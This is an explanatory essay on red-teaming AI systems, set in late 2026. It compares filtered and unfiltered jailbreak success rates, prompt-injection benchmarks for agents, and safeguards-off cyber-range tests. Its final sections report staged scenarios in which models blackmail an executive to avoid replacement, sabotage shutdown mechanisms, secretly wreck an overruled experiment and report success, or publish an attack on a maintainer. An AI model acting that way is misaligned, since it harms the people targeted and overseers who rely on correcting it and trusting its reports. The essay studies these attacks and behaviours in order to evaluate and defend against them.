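An attacker can also adapt to the filter. Suppose they reword the jailbreak so that the model refuses 90 per cent of attempts, the filter catches 7 per cent, and 3 per cent still succeed. The attack success rate is the same as before, but three in ten of the attempts that get past the model now succeed. The chance of success before the account closes is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent, so one or two accounts will usually be enough. A red team that reported only the 3 per cent would miss this. The chain could also count refusals towards the limit, which would bring both versions down to about 9 per cent per account, but it would then ban some customers who had only asked clumsily worded questions.

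Some attackers need more than one answer. OpenAI is less worried about a single answer getting past one layer in biology because it expects an attacker to need repeated help with problems specific to their own work. In the pharmacy example, an attacker who used the original jailbreak and needed five separate answers would go through about 32 accounts on average, but one good answer may be enough to forge a prescription.

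Multiplying the failure rates of separate layers can also be misleading. Suppose the chain's filter, tested alone on the full set of jailbreak prompts, misses 5 per cent of them, and the bare model answers 60 per cent. Multiplying the two gives 3 per cent, but the actual success rate could be anywhere from zero, if the model refuses every prompt the filter misses, to 5 per cent, if it answers them all. Wang, Knight and colleagues therefore recommend testing each safeguard separately as well as in the full system. Two safeguards that miss the same attacks may be no better than one. OpenAI trains Astra's refusals on biology separately from its filters to make such shared failures less likely.

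### Known jailbreaks against ordinary filters

Researchers have started to repeat old jailbreak tests with filters in place. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested ten published attacks with 417 harmful requests, using several widely available filters to check both the prompts and the models' answers. Nearly every attack could be detected by at least one filter, and they concluded that earlier studies may have overestimated how well jailbreaks work in practice. The filters made a large difference for Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model.

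| Attack | Success rate without a filter | Gets past OpenAI's moderation filter | Gets past Llama Guard | Gets past GradSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 99% | 0% | 0% | 22% |
| AutoDAN | 98% | 37% | 13% | 24% |
| PAIR | 94% | 18% | 9% | 8% |
| DrAttack | 67% | 29% | 26% | 91% |

The last three columns include attempts that got past the filter but then failed because the model refused or gave a useless answer, so they are not success rates. The success rate with a filter can't be higher than the lower of the two figures, so PAIR would succeed at most 9 per cent of the time against Mistral behind Llama Guard.

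Counting an attack as caught if at least one filter detects it also favours the defender. DrAttack, which splits a harmful request into innocent-looking parts, got past GradSafe 91 per cent of the time. Llama Guard would have caught most of those attempts, but that would not help a company that had chosen GradSafe. The attacks also predate the test and targeted models alone, so most were not designed to avoid these filters. The results are good evidence about someone who copies a jailbreak from the internet, but much weaker evidence about someone who has studied the filter.

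### Attacks adapted to the whole system

OpenAI red-teamed Astra together with its cyber and biological safeguards. The red team reran earlier cyber jailbreaks and systematic variations on them, but none produced a working exploit on the benchmark it used. Automated searches for new techniques, however, found jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. OpenAI then added protections against these jailbreaks and continues to test those protections with new attacks.

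The searchers had advantages an outsider would lack. They could read the model's private reasoning and the internal rules of the safeguards, and one part of the search used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on a high-end graphics chip. Their success shows that the full system had weaknesses, but an ordinary criminal might not have found them.

OpenAI also gave four private red-teaming companies a special interface that showed which layer had blocked each attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required it to unlock forbidden help without making the model much worse at the task. As with failed gradient attacks, their failure is more reassuring because they had extra access. But the testing period was limited, and OpenAI expects that some universal jailbreaks exist for any model of this kind.

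### Stop signs and commercial cars

Self-driving car researchers have found a similar gap between a model and the product built around it. Since 2017, several papers have shown that stickers or posters can hide a traffic sign from an image-recognition model, or make the model detect a sign that isn't there. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried the hiding attacks on four commercial car models from best-selling US brands. They first checked that their versions of the attacks worked about as well as the originals on research models, so poor copies probably don't explain the results on the cars.

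The attack had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of sign, attack, research model and car, but it worked every time in the other two. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers. Despite the low average, people who own a car with the vulnerable function are still at risk.

Part of the explanation seems to be that once a car has recognised a stop sign, it keeps the sign and its location in memory until it has driven past. An attack that hides the sign therefore has to work on every camera image the car processes. If it works on 90 per cent of images and the car processes 20, the sign stays hidden only about 12 per cent of the time (0.9²⁰), assuming the images are independent. Images taken in quick succession are not independent, so this is only a rough illustration. Using a similar but more careful calculation, Wang, Xie and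 colleagues found that some attacks with published success rates of 50 to 90 per cent would succeed at most 6.6 per cent of the time against a car with this kind of memory.

The same memory helps an attacker trying to make the car detect a sign that doesn't exist, because one false detection is enough. An attack that works on only 10 per cent of looks would succeed about 88 per cent of the time over 20 independent looks. Testing the recognition model alone would therefore overestimate the danger from hidden signs and underestimate the danger from fake ones. The team did not test fake signs on the commercial cars, so the conclusion about fake signs rests on the mathematics.

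Attacks designed for a commercial system can work against it. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that signs designed to fool a commercial car's system, without access to its inner workings, consistently did so in real driving. Some attacks in the later study may have failed because they were designed for other models, just as the old jailbreaks were not designed for filters.

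### Models that refuse in chat and comply as agents

A deployed system can also be easier to attack than the model inside it. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers, compares this to household cleaners that are safe alone but dangerous when mixed. A model that seems harmless in conversation may be dangerous when a product connects it to a web browser or payment system.

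*Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*, from a team that included Scale researchers, tested this with 100 harmful tasks for agents that use a browser. The models refused the instructions as chatbots but often carried them out as agents. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) succeeded 12 per cent of the time in chat. As a browser agent, it complied with 74 per cent of the tasks when asked directly. The survey also reports a figure of 100 per cent for several jailbreaks combined, but that allows the attacker more tries, so 12 and 74 per cent are the fairer comparison.

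The survey cites similar findings for other agents. One web agent failed to refuse 46.6 per cent of a set of malicious tasks, although the model alone refused all of them. Placing models inside coding agents raised attack success rates by a factor of 1.6 on average. These models are now old, and developers have trained newer ones on agent tasks, but the results are still a good reason not to use a chat test as evidence about an agent.

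### What can an injection attacker control?

Attackers can also target an agent without talking to it, through indirect prompt injection, in which they hide instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page or an email. The realism of a test of this attack depends heavily on how much of that material the attacker can write.

In *AgentDojo* (2024), a widely used set of injection tests, attacks on a GPT-4o agent succeeded 92 per cent of the time in one group of tasks, where the agent browsed the web and posted messages for a team. The paper suggests the rate was so high because the attacker controlled much of the text that the agent's tools returned. An attacker who could add only one comment to a long page might succeed much less often.

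*WASP* tests web agents against a more limited attacker, an ordinary user who can write posts or comments on a website but can't change the site itself. Simple injections written by people still partly succeeded in up to 86 per cent of cases, meaning that the agent started to follow them. But the agents often failed to complete the attacker's task, which the paper calls "security by incompetence". This protection is real for now but could disappear with the next upgrade, since a better agent may also be better at completing the attacker's task. Counting only completed attacks will therefore underestimate the future risk, though counting every partial success will overestimate the present one.

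A realistic attack can also be too weak to test a defence. *ceLLMate* (2025), which proposes restrictions on what browser agents may do, criticises *WASP* for relying on fixed attacks that rarely succeed from start to finish against modern models. If an attack fails even without the defence, it can't show whether the defence would have stopped it. The researchers instead wrote 12 scripts that directly carried out the attacker's goals on a copy of the software site GitLab, as if an injection had completely taken over the agent. As in an assumed-breach test, the result shows whether the restrictions hold after a takeover, but not how often one would happen.

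*Render Before Reading* (2026) reports that no attempt to inject instructions into an agent running Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded with the default prompt. In the records, the agent often put off financial actions because it treated the details as incomplete. The researchers then added a system prompt telling the agent that it had enough information and should not ask for clarification. Some attacks then succeeded, which let the researchers compare defences. The change was sensible for that purpose, but the resulting success rates don't apply to the default configuration. They may well apply to a company that gives its own agent a similar instruction because customers find the questions annoying.

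Injections still succeed in realistic tests of recent models. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* reports that they worked in 25 per cent of realistic web tasks on average across six models, from 13 per cent for GPT-5 to 43 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. For Astra with its safeguards on, the testing company Gray Swan estimated an 8.5 per cent chance of at least one success in 15 attempts per scenario, compared with 27.0 per cent for Sol. In OpenAI's internal test, Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of indirect injections, but that figure is an average over single attacks of a different kind. The Gray Swan estimate is more relevant to an attacker who can plant instructions on many web pages.

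### Safeguards too strict to deploy

Developers, like attackers, can make the mistake of testing a configuration that nobody will use. For example, a filter that blocked every message would stop every jailbreak, but no company could sell a product that used it.

Anthropic faced a milder version of this problem with an early prototype of its constitutional classifiers, which are filters trained on examples generated from a written list of allowed and forbidden content. More than 180 people spent over 3,000 hours attacking the prototype, and none found a universal jailbreak. But Anthropic could not deploy it because it refused too many harmless requests and required too much extra computation. The company then built a version whose refusal rate on ordinary traffic was only 0.38 percentage points higher than the unprotected model's. When it invited the public to attack a system with the new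 classifiers in February 2025, one participant found a universal jailbreak in about a week, so the prototype's record did not carry over to a version that customers could use.

Later work has tried to keep the protection while using less computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming in which nobody found a universal jailbreak that consistently drew highly detailed answers to all the target questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The system added less than a fortieth as much computation as a simpler classifier in the same paper. This result is more useful than the prototype's because the system is practical to run in a real product.

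Astra's safeguards also hindered some legitimate users. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found that Astra with its safeguards on refused 82.9 per cent of the requests it should refuse, compared with 66.2 per cent for Sol, but allowed 95.3 per cent of harmless requests, compared with 99 per cent for Sol. OpenAI warned before the release that the extra checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

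Account bans make false alarms more damaging. If the pharmacy's filter wrongly flags one harmless message in 100, a customer who sends 100 messages has about an 8 per cent chance of collecting three flags and losing the account. The chain would soon have to relax the rule or the filter, and any earlier red-team result would then describe an outdated version of the website.

### Should red teams test the model or the system?

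Wang, Knight and colleagues at Scale AI want red teams to give priority to the system. They distinguish the model, a trained neural network, from the product built on it and from the system, which also includes monitoring, staff, users and everything else around the product. They think red teams can't judge whether an answer is harmful without knowing the product. A tool for novelists may need to write violent scenes that would be unacceptable from a children's maths tutor.

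They also argue that defenders have more options with a system than with a model alone. Many harms require a long series of requests, so a company may detect and ban a user before they do much damage, or fix a newly discovered weakness before others exploit it. They acknowledge that this argument doesn't cover cases in which a single answer could be catastrophic.

One argument for testing the model alone is that it takes fewer attempts to find jailbreaks that work. In the pharmacy example, a red team would see 20 times as many successful jailbreaks on the bare model as on the website for the same number of attempts, and could learn much faster which ones work on the model. Wang, Knight and colleagues themselves accept that one general jailbreak can make many products vulnerable. Outside researchers can also repeat a test on a fixed open-weight model, but not on a commercial system whose owner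 may change the filters the next day.

Attackers can retrain open-weight models instead of jailbreaking them, so these models are a weaker reason for testing models on their own than they may seem. Wang, Knight and colleagues accept, though, that testing a model with attacks that use its weights may help a developer who plans to offer the model only through the developer's own interface.

Their own advice to test safeguards separately also requires testing the model alone, and OpenAI runs many of its safety tests this way to check that the model's own behaviour is good enough. The disagreement is therefore mostly about priorities, which should depend on who is testing. The pharmacy chain should spend most of its budget on attacking its own website, with the real filter, reordering tool and sign-up checks. The company that supplies the model should put more effort into testing the model itself,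 because some of its customers will build products with much weaker safeguards than the pharmacy's.

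## When should a model be tested with its safeguards switched off?

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network. Wang, Knight and colleagues want red teams to give priority to whole systems, but AISI tested the models without their cyber safeguards, a configuration that OpenAI doesn't offer the public. AISI had good reasons for this, but they support a narrower conclusion than the one in many headlines.

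### The Zero Energy test

A cyber range is a simulated network that a model tries to break into on its own. AISI's earlier ranges contained a weak route for models to find, but the new range, Zero Energy, does not. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says the new range also has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, a range that Claude Mythos Preview completed in April.

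In *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, the security journalist Zorz (2026) summarises the set-up described in AISI's technical report. Zero Energy imitates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate corporate, management and research sections, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that watches individual machines for attacks. Each model started on an attacker's computer with a network connection but no login details. AISI gave it only a goal, which was to gain control of the research section's Windows machines by recovering the hash (a scrambled form) of the main administrator's password.

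| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. GPT-6.2 Astra won all 12 of its runs, but its true success rate is still somewhat uncertain, because a model that solved the range only 78 per cent of the time would win 12 in a row about one time in 20.

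Both Astra models did original security research during the test. They formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its earlier ranges.

### How the test differed from a real attack

AISI chose to test without safeguards so that refusals wouldn't hide the models' hacking ability. The result therefore doesn't show what a member of the public could do with either model, as AISI notes in the abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The version of GPT-6.2 Astra that AISI tested also differed slightly from the one customers got. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI tested the model from 10 to 13 November, before its release. OpenAI says it launched the model with tighter safeguards against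 higher-risk hacking requests.

In the simulation, Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI system investigated or responded to alerts. The test therefore can't show whether the models would have escaped notice on a live network. This is a large gap, because a typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra lasted 15 hours and included a lot of trial and error. A security team that looked into an alert within an hour or two might have disconnected the attacker's computer long before the run ended. The gap matters less for a company where nobody watches the network at night.

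AISI knew about this gap. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports that, after testing Mythos Preview in April, AISI said it could not be sure the model would succeed against well-defended systems and wanted to build ranges with endpoint detection and real-time incident response. Zero Energy has endpoint protection but no incident response.

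The simulation also had smaller limits. AISI turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that helps protect password hashes in memory from theft, because it worked badly on the simulated machines. This could have helped a model whose goal was a password hash, though there are other ways to get one. The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network had no cloud services or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search through. It isn't clear whether a more typical network would have been easier or harder for them.

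The internal foothold was a mistake. Zorz reports that an error in the router's settings let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the internet-facing machines. AISI describes this as starting from assumed compromise, much like the assumed-breach tests that companies run on purpose. The result therefore doesn't show that either model could have broken in from the internet, though the models did get a long way, from a foothold with no login details to control of the research section. The next version of the range will test the two starting points separately.

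The mistake also affects how well the result supports OpenAI's "Critical" rating. OpenAI lists two ways a model can reach that level. The second is to devise and carry out new "end-to-end" attacks on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. AISI concluded that its results support the rating on this point. There is good evidence that the attack was new and that the model worked without guidance, but the attack skipped the outer defences, so "end-to-end" somewhat overstates what it did.

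AISI says that its results are "a floor, not a ceiling". This is a fair description of the models' ability, since a bigger budget, better software around the model or a skilled human partner could have improved the results. But the models' success rate against real companies could be well below 12 out of 12 if a security team were on duty.

### What are safeguards-off tests for?

A developer needs to know what a safeguard must hold back before deciding how strong to make it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development, and had therefore expanded testing of the model's safeguards.

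Testing a model without its safeguards is also useful because safeguards can fail. OpenAI expects that some universal jailbreaks exist for Astra, and once somebody finds one, the damage depends on what the model can do without its safeguards. If the pharmacy chain knows what its assistant could do to prescription records with the filter off, it can limit the reordering tool so that a filter failure does little harm.

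A capability result also usually stays valid longer than a safeguard result. OpenAI can change a filter overnight, which makes earlier tests of the filter out of date, but a model that can take over a network keeps that ability when the filter changes.

Somebody who steals a model's weights gets the model without its surrounding safeguards and can train away its refusals. In March 2023, about a week after Meta announced its LLaMA model and began sharing it with approved researchers, somebody posted the weights online for anyone to download. A test with safeguards off is close to the configuration an attacker with stolen weights would use. The attacker's budget still matters, because running a leading model at a useful speed takes many expensive chips. A foreign intelligence service could manage this more easily than a lone criminal.

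Two other groups can legally access models with weaker safeguards: vetted customers, to whom developers give less restricted versions, and people who download open-weight models.

### One model, several levels of access

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same model with different safeguards, so a single test of its hacking ability is relevant to both. The safeguards need separate tests, because a good result for Fable's filters doesn't show that Mythos's safeguards would prevent misuse by a customer or by someone who gets into a customer's account. In 2026, members of a Discord group got into the earlier Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations, by guessing its web address and using a contractor's access.

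Other companies have similar arrangements. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that Google keeps the most cyber-capable configuration of Gemini 3.8 Flash behind a separate access level. OpenAI's Daybreak programme for cyber defenders has two levels, Blue and Red. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* gives the results of a test that OpenAI ran in August 2026 using requests for advanced hacking work, such as gaining extra privileges on a computer.

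| Configuration | Requests answered |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95% |

Daybreak Blue removed the filters around Sol but made almost no difference to these requests. OpenAI explains that Sol still refuses some requests without the filters, such as requests to test the security of live systems. OpenAI therefore trained a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to refuse less often. A safeguards-off test that only switched off Sol's filters would mostly have measured Sol's trained refusals.

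The same level of access can also affect another model very differently. Daybreak Blue greatly increased the share of exploit-writing tasks that Astra completed. Those tasks were defensive and differed from Sol's, so the two models' results aren't directly comparable. Still, a tester can't assume that Daybreak Blue removes the same amount of protection from both.

Even the most permissive access usually differs from a safeguards-off test. OpenAI still monitors Daybreak customers and can suspend them. *GPT‑6 Cyber*, OpenAI's November 2026 announcement, describes a newer model for security researchers, trained to stay within the scope they set. A vetted customer could therefore get plenty of help breaking into a test network but still have trouble using the model to attack a competitor. Zero Energy is much closer to this customer's configuration than to the public's, but it matches neither.

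### Models that anybody can change

Whoever runs an open-weight model controls its safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports mid-2026 tests of two of the strongest Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, in which safeguards hardly interfered. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, mainly when it involved reverse engineering, but the testers got past these refusals by asking again a few times.

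The same study gives developers of closed models another reason to test without safeguards. The two open-weight models performed about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier, so a safeguards-off test of a closed model may give early warning of what anyone will later be able to download. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026. If the gap stayed the same, an open-weight model with similar hacking ability would appear between January and April 2027. This estimate is rough because AISI based its comparison on much easier ranges than Zero Energy, and it warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026.

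Before releasing an open-weight model, a developer can try to do what a capable attacker would do to it afterwards. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, released in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained the model to stop refusing and then tried to make it as dangerous as it could. For biology, OpenAI gave the model a web browser and trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats. For cybersecurity, it trained the model on hacking competitions in which players break into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

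The retrained model still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" level in both fields. It was slightly better at biology than other open-weight models of the time, but not by enough to change much. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

Training an open-weight model as an attacker would is a much better test than counting its refusals, since an attacker would remove those first. Few attackers could match OpenAI's training methods and computing power, so its estimate of what they could do was probably cautious for 2025. The estimate may not stay cautious, because OpenAI can't withdraw the weights and later attackers can use better training methods, better tools and examples written by stronger models. OpenAI also had an interest in the result, since it was judging whether its own product was safe to release.

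### Can tampering show the most that prompts could achieve?

Testing a model by changing its internals may also be useful when attackers can only type prompts. A red team that searches for jailbreaks shows that a model is at least as unsafe as the worst answer the team finds, but another team might find something worse. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), by Zora Che, Stephen Casper and colleagues, instead aims for an upper estimate of how unsafe a model could be, by giving testers more power than any user would have.

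Che and colleagues studied versions of Llama 3 8B that had undergone "unlearning", training meant to remove knowledge, in this case of hazardous biology. They attacked these models with five methods that change the prompt and six that tamper with the model, either by training it further or by altering its activations as it runs. Success rates for tampering helped predict how well prompt attacks would do, including prompt attacks not used to make the prediction, and tended to overestimate their success. Sixteen steps of further training were enough to undo even the best unlearning methods. Because so little training brought the knowledge back, it had probably been in the models all along.

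Tampering with a model's weights should be at least as powerful as prompting it. If some prompt can get an answer out of a model, some change to the weights can too, because a tester who knew the answer could train the model to give it. In practice, testers try only a few changes and may miss the one that matters, so tampering gives a cautious estimate of what prompts could achieve, not a guaranteed maximum.

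Retraining a model to remove its safeguards can overstate the risk from jailbreaks. Suppose a model scores 30 per cent on a test of dangerous knowledge, and experts consider 60 per cent worrying. If thorough retraining raises the score only to 35, jailbreaks are unlikely to raise it to 60. But if retraining raises it to 70, the model may have learned the material during retraining, and perhaps no prompt would have got the score above 40. For a closed model, a low score after retraining is therefore reassuring, while a high one is a reason to investigate further. For an open-weight model, attackers can do the retraining themselves, so a score of 70 is already a warning.

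### Does a test without the failsafe prove anything?

Safeguards-off tests face the same objection as the first KataGo attack, that breaking one component shows little about the whole system. OpenAI built filters and refusals because the model needs them, so it is unsurprising that the model is dangerous without them.

The Zero Energy results suggest that disabling safeguards is not enough to produce a break-in. AISI also disabled the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every time, even though it apparently had the same accidental foothold and faced no defenders either. The difference in results must come largely from the models' abilities, which is what AISI wanted to measure.

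The objection is right when removing the safeguard is enough to guarantee the result. If the pharmacy's red team disconnects the filter and then reports that harmful answers reach the customer unfiltered, it has learned nothing. Similarly, if a developer trains a model to comply with every request, that model's compliance is not evidence about whether the original model would refuse.

A test with safeguards switched off is not enough to support a claim about a system that still has them. This applies even when the safeguard belongs to the target rather than the model, as in a test by the security company Irregular. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found a flaw in the part of a common browser that runs code from web pages, and wrote an exploit that could run its own code there. But the browser's sandbox, which keeps such code away from the rest of the computer, was off during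 the test. Irregular says that the flaw alone would not fully compromise a browser with ordinary settings. The result shows that Astra could do one difficult part of the attack, but a claim that it could take over people's computers through their browsers would need evidence that it could also escape the sandbox.

The objection is weaker when a real group of people can reach the weakened configuration, as with open-weight models. Testers are one such group. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer of 2026. In most cases they used basic methods, such as reusing exposed login details. A model in a configuration that exists only inside a laboratory can still do harm if the laboratory's network connects to outside networks. AISI kept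 internet access off throughout the Zero Energy test.

### From capability to risk

A capability result becomes a claim about risk only in combination with other evidence. Consider one route by which attackers can reach a model, such as public accounts. The expected number of successful attacks by that route is

*N* × *s* × *c* × *d*

Here *N* is the number of attempts, *s* is the chance that the model's safeguards let the whole attack through, *c* is the chance that the model can carry it out if nobody interferes, and *d* is the chance that the target's defenders fail to stop it. Zero Energy provides evidence about *c* for one small network and an attacker who is already inside. The total risk is the sum of the results for every route.

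In a made-up example, *c* is 100 per cent and defenders miss one attack in five.

| Route | Attempts per year | Safeguards let the attack through | Successful attacks per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public accounts | 1,000 | 1% | 2 |
| Stolen accounts of vetted customers | 20 | 50% | 2 |
| Stolen weights | 5 | 100% | 1 |

The public safeguards in this example stop 99 per cent of the attacks they face, but three of the five successful attacks come from the 25 attempts that avoid them. Halving the public safeguards' failure rate would prevent only one successful attack a year, so the developer might do better to protect its vetted customers' accounts. If the model couldn't carry out the attack, no attempt would succeed, however weak the safeguards were.

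The four numbers aren't independent. A jailbreak can make a model worse at its task, so *c* may be lower for an attacker who uses one than in the safeguards-off test. Attackers skilled enough to get past the safeguards may also be better at avoiding the target's defenders.

The speed of an attack also affects *s*, so a new model can make an existing safeguard less effective just by working faster. Suppose OpenAI's monitors have a 10 per cent chance of noticing and stopping an attack in each hour. An attack lasting 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median on Zero Energy, would escape them about 1 per cent of the time (0.9⁴²·⁶). An attack lasting 15.4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median, would escape them about 20 per cent of the time. The real difference is probably smaller, because real monitors check messages, and a faster model may send more of them per hour.

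For the same reason, a refusal rate, such as Astra's on OpenAI's jailbreak prompts, is a poor estimate of *s* for a long attack. An attacker on Zero Energy would need the model's cooperation for many hours while the filters and account reviews were running. A suitable safeguard test would give red-teamers the deployed product and measure whether they could keep it working on a complete attack for that long.

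AISI and OpenAI both treat a model's capabilities and its safeguards as separate questions. When AISI tested GPT-5.5 earlier in 2026, it evaluated the model's hacking ability on its own cyber ranges and assessed OpenAI's safeguards in a separate exercise, according to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate chapters on capabilities, threat modelling and safeguards.

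News coverage often keeps only the capability result. The Polish headline of Benchmark.pl's *ChatGPT złamał brytyjskie zabezpieczenia w 5 godzin. Eksperci budowali je miesiącami* (2026) means that ChatGPT broke British security in five hours and that experts had spent months building it. AISI didn't test ChatGPT, which is the product the public uses and has safeguards. Five hours was the time of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, a third of the median. As Thesis9 points out, the months are how long the test took to build, not how long human attackers would have taken to pass it. Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, and Constantin also put the fastest time in their headlines, though Constantin mentioned the missing safeguards directly underneath.

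A short article can cover a model's behavior both with and without safeguards. When OpenAI announced its plans for Astra in September, Fortune (2026) reported that, in a test, the model had found and used two previously unknown flaws, and that it was more likely than Sol to refuse inappropriate requests. From both facts, a reader can see that the model is more dangerous without its safeguards and harder to misuse with them.

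A reader who learns only that the safeguards were off may make the opposite mistake and ignore the result. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which had reviewed Zero Energy's design, responded by telling all organisations that progress in AI had changed the risks they face (*A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, 2026). A week earlier, the agency had reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), these attackers exploited only familiar weaknesses, using cheap open-weight models or access bought from illegal resellers. Their attacks fell far short of what the Astra models did on Zero Energy, but many of these attackers never had to get past OpenAI's safeguards.

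## Do staged scenarios show how a model behaves in real use?

Even with every safeguard on, a test can differ from real use because the testers made up the situation. The model may be reading emails from a fictional company or a fake shutdown notice. Researchers stage these scenarios to see whether a model will do harm that no user has asked for, which jailbreak tests don't measure. Critics often reply that the staging caused the harm.

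### Blackmail at an invented company

In the best-known example, from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), an AI model handles email at a fictional company. The messages show that the company is about to replace the model, and that the person in charge of the replacement is having an affair. Nobody suggests using this information. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash still resorted to blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent. According to Willison's blog post, also titled *Agentic Misalignment*, a version of the scenario in the Claude 4 system card had already attracted a lot of media attention. Anthropic then tested 16 models and found the problem in other companies' models as well as its own. It compares a model that behaves this way to a trusted employee who turns against the company.

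Anthropic had deliberately closed off the model's other options so that blackmail was the obvious way out. Models tended to choose ethical ways to reach their goals when they had any, and Anthropic knew of no case of blackmail by a model in real use at the time. The 96 per cent blackmail rate therefore applies only to this situation, and nobody can use it to estimate how often an ordinary office assistant would blackmail anyone.

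Critics also objected to the wording of the instructions. In *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, thezvi quotes Wyatt Walls on a test suggesting that the model's self-preservation depended on one line in the system prompt about its ability to continue pursuing its goals. Walls thought the line was an obvious hint but still found the result worrying, because many real prompts will also be badly written. In *Literature Review*, jeybird248 reports that models assured of their survival still leaked confidential information when this served the goals in their system prompt, so the threat of replacement wasn't essential.

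*Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, a response to Anthropic's results, accepts that the scenarios are somewhat contrived but defends their use. One good reason to use them is that they can reveal a risk of blackmail before a real person is blackmailed. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case that has since happened outside a test. A volunteer who maintains a popular programming library rejected code from an autonomous AI agent, and the agent then published a personal attack on the volunteer to force a change of mind. This case makes it harder to dismiss coercion by AI agents as a product of staging, but it doesn't support the 96 per cent figure.

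Anthropic has also reported that newer models misbehave much less in the original blackmail scenarios. Like the retrained KataGo, those models might still fail a new test. Lynch and colleagues wrote new scenarios and ran them in Petri, an Anthropic tool in which one AI model simulates another's environment. In one scenario, the model is a research agent at an AI company, and the project lead has overruled its ethical objection to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times in secret. In one run it replaced the experiment's key data with zeros and reported success. Only one of the other 11 models interfered in secret, in one of its 20 runs.

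Lynch and colleagues warn against using these counts to rank models. They were looking for failures, and they refined this scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so another model might fail in a version that nobody tried. Twenty runs is also a small sample, so a model that misbehaved in none of them could still misbehave up to about 16 per cent of the time.

### Did the models resist shutdown or misread their instructions?

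In *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), of the non-profit Palisade Research, gave AI models simple maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that its computer would shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down", three OpenAI models still sometimes sabotaged the mechanism, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time.

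Commenters pointed out that the instructions conflicted, since a model can't finish the problems after a shutdown. The researchers tried four clearer versions, which reduced sabotage but didn't end it. OpenAI's codex-mini prevented the shutdown in 47 per cent of runs even though they had told it to allow one "even if you have not completed the task". Sabotage rose when they warned the model that it would "never run again", but Schlatter and colleagues thought the models had probably recognised this as fiction.

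Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs of each version.

| What Gemini was told | Runs in which it complied |
|---|---|
| Nothing about a shutdown until the notice arrived | 7% |
| A shutdown notice might arrive, and it must comply | 84% |
| Complying took precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| As above, and the shutdown would wipe the model and replace it | 100% |
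| To shut down only after it had submitted its answers | 100% |

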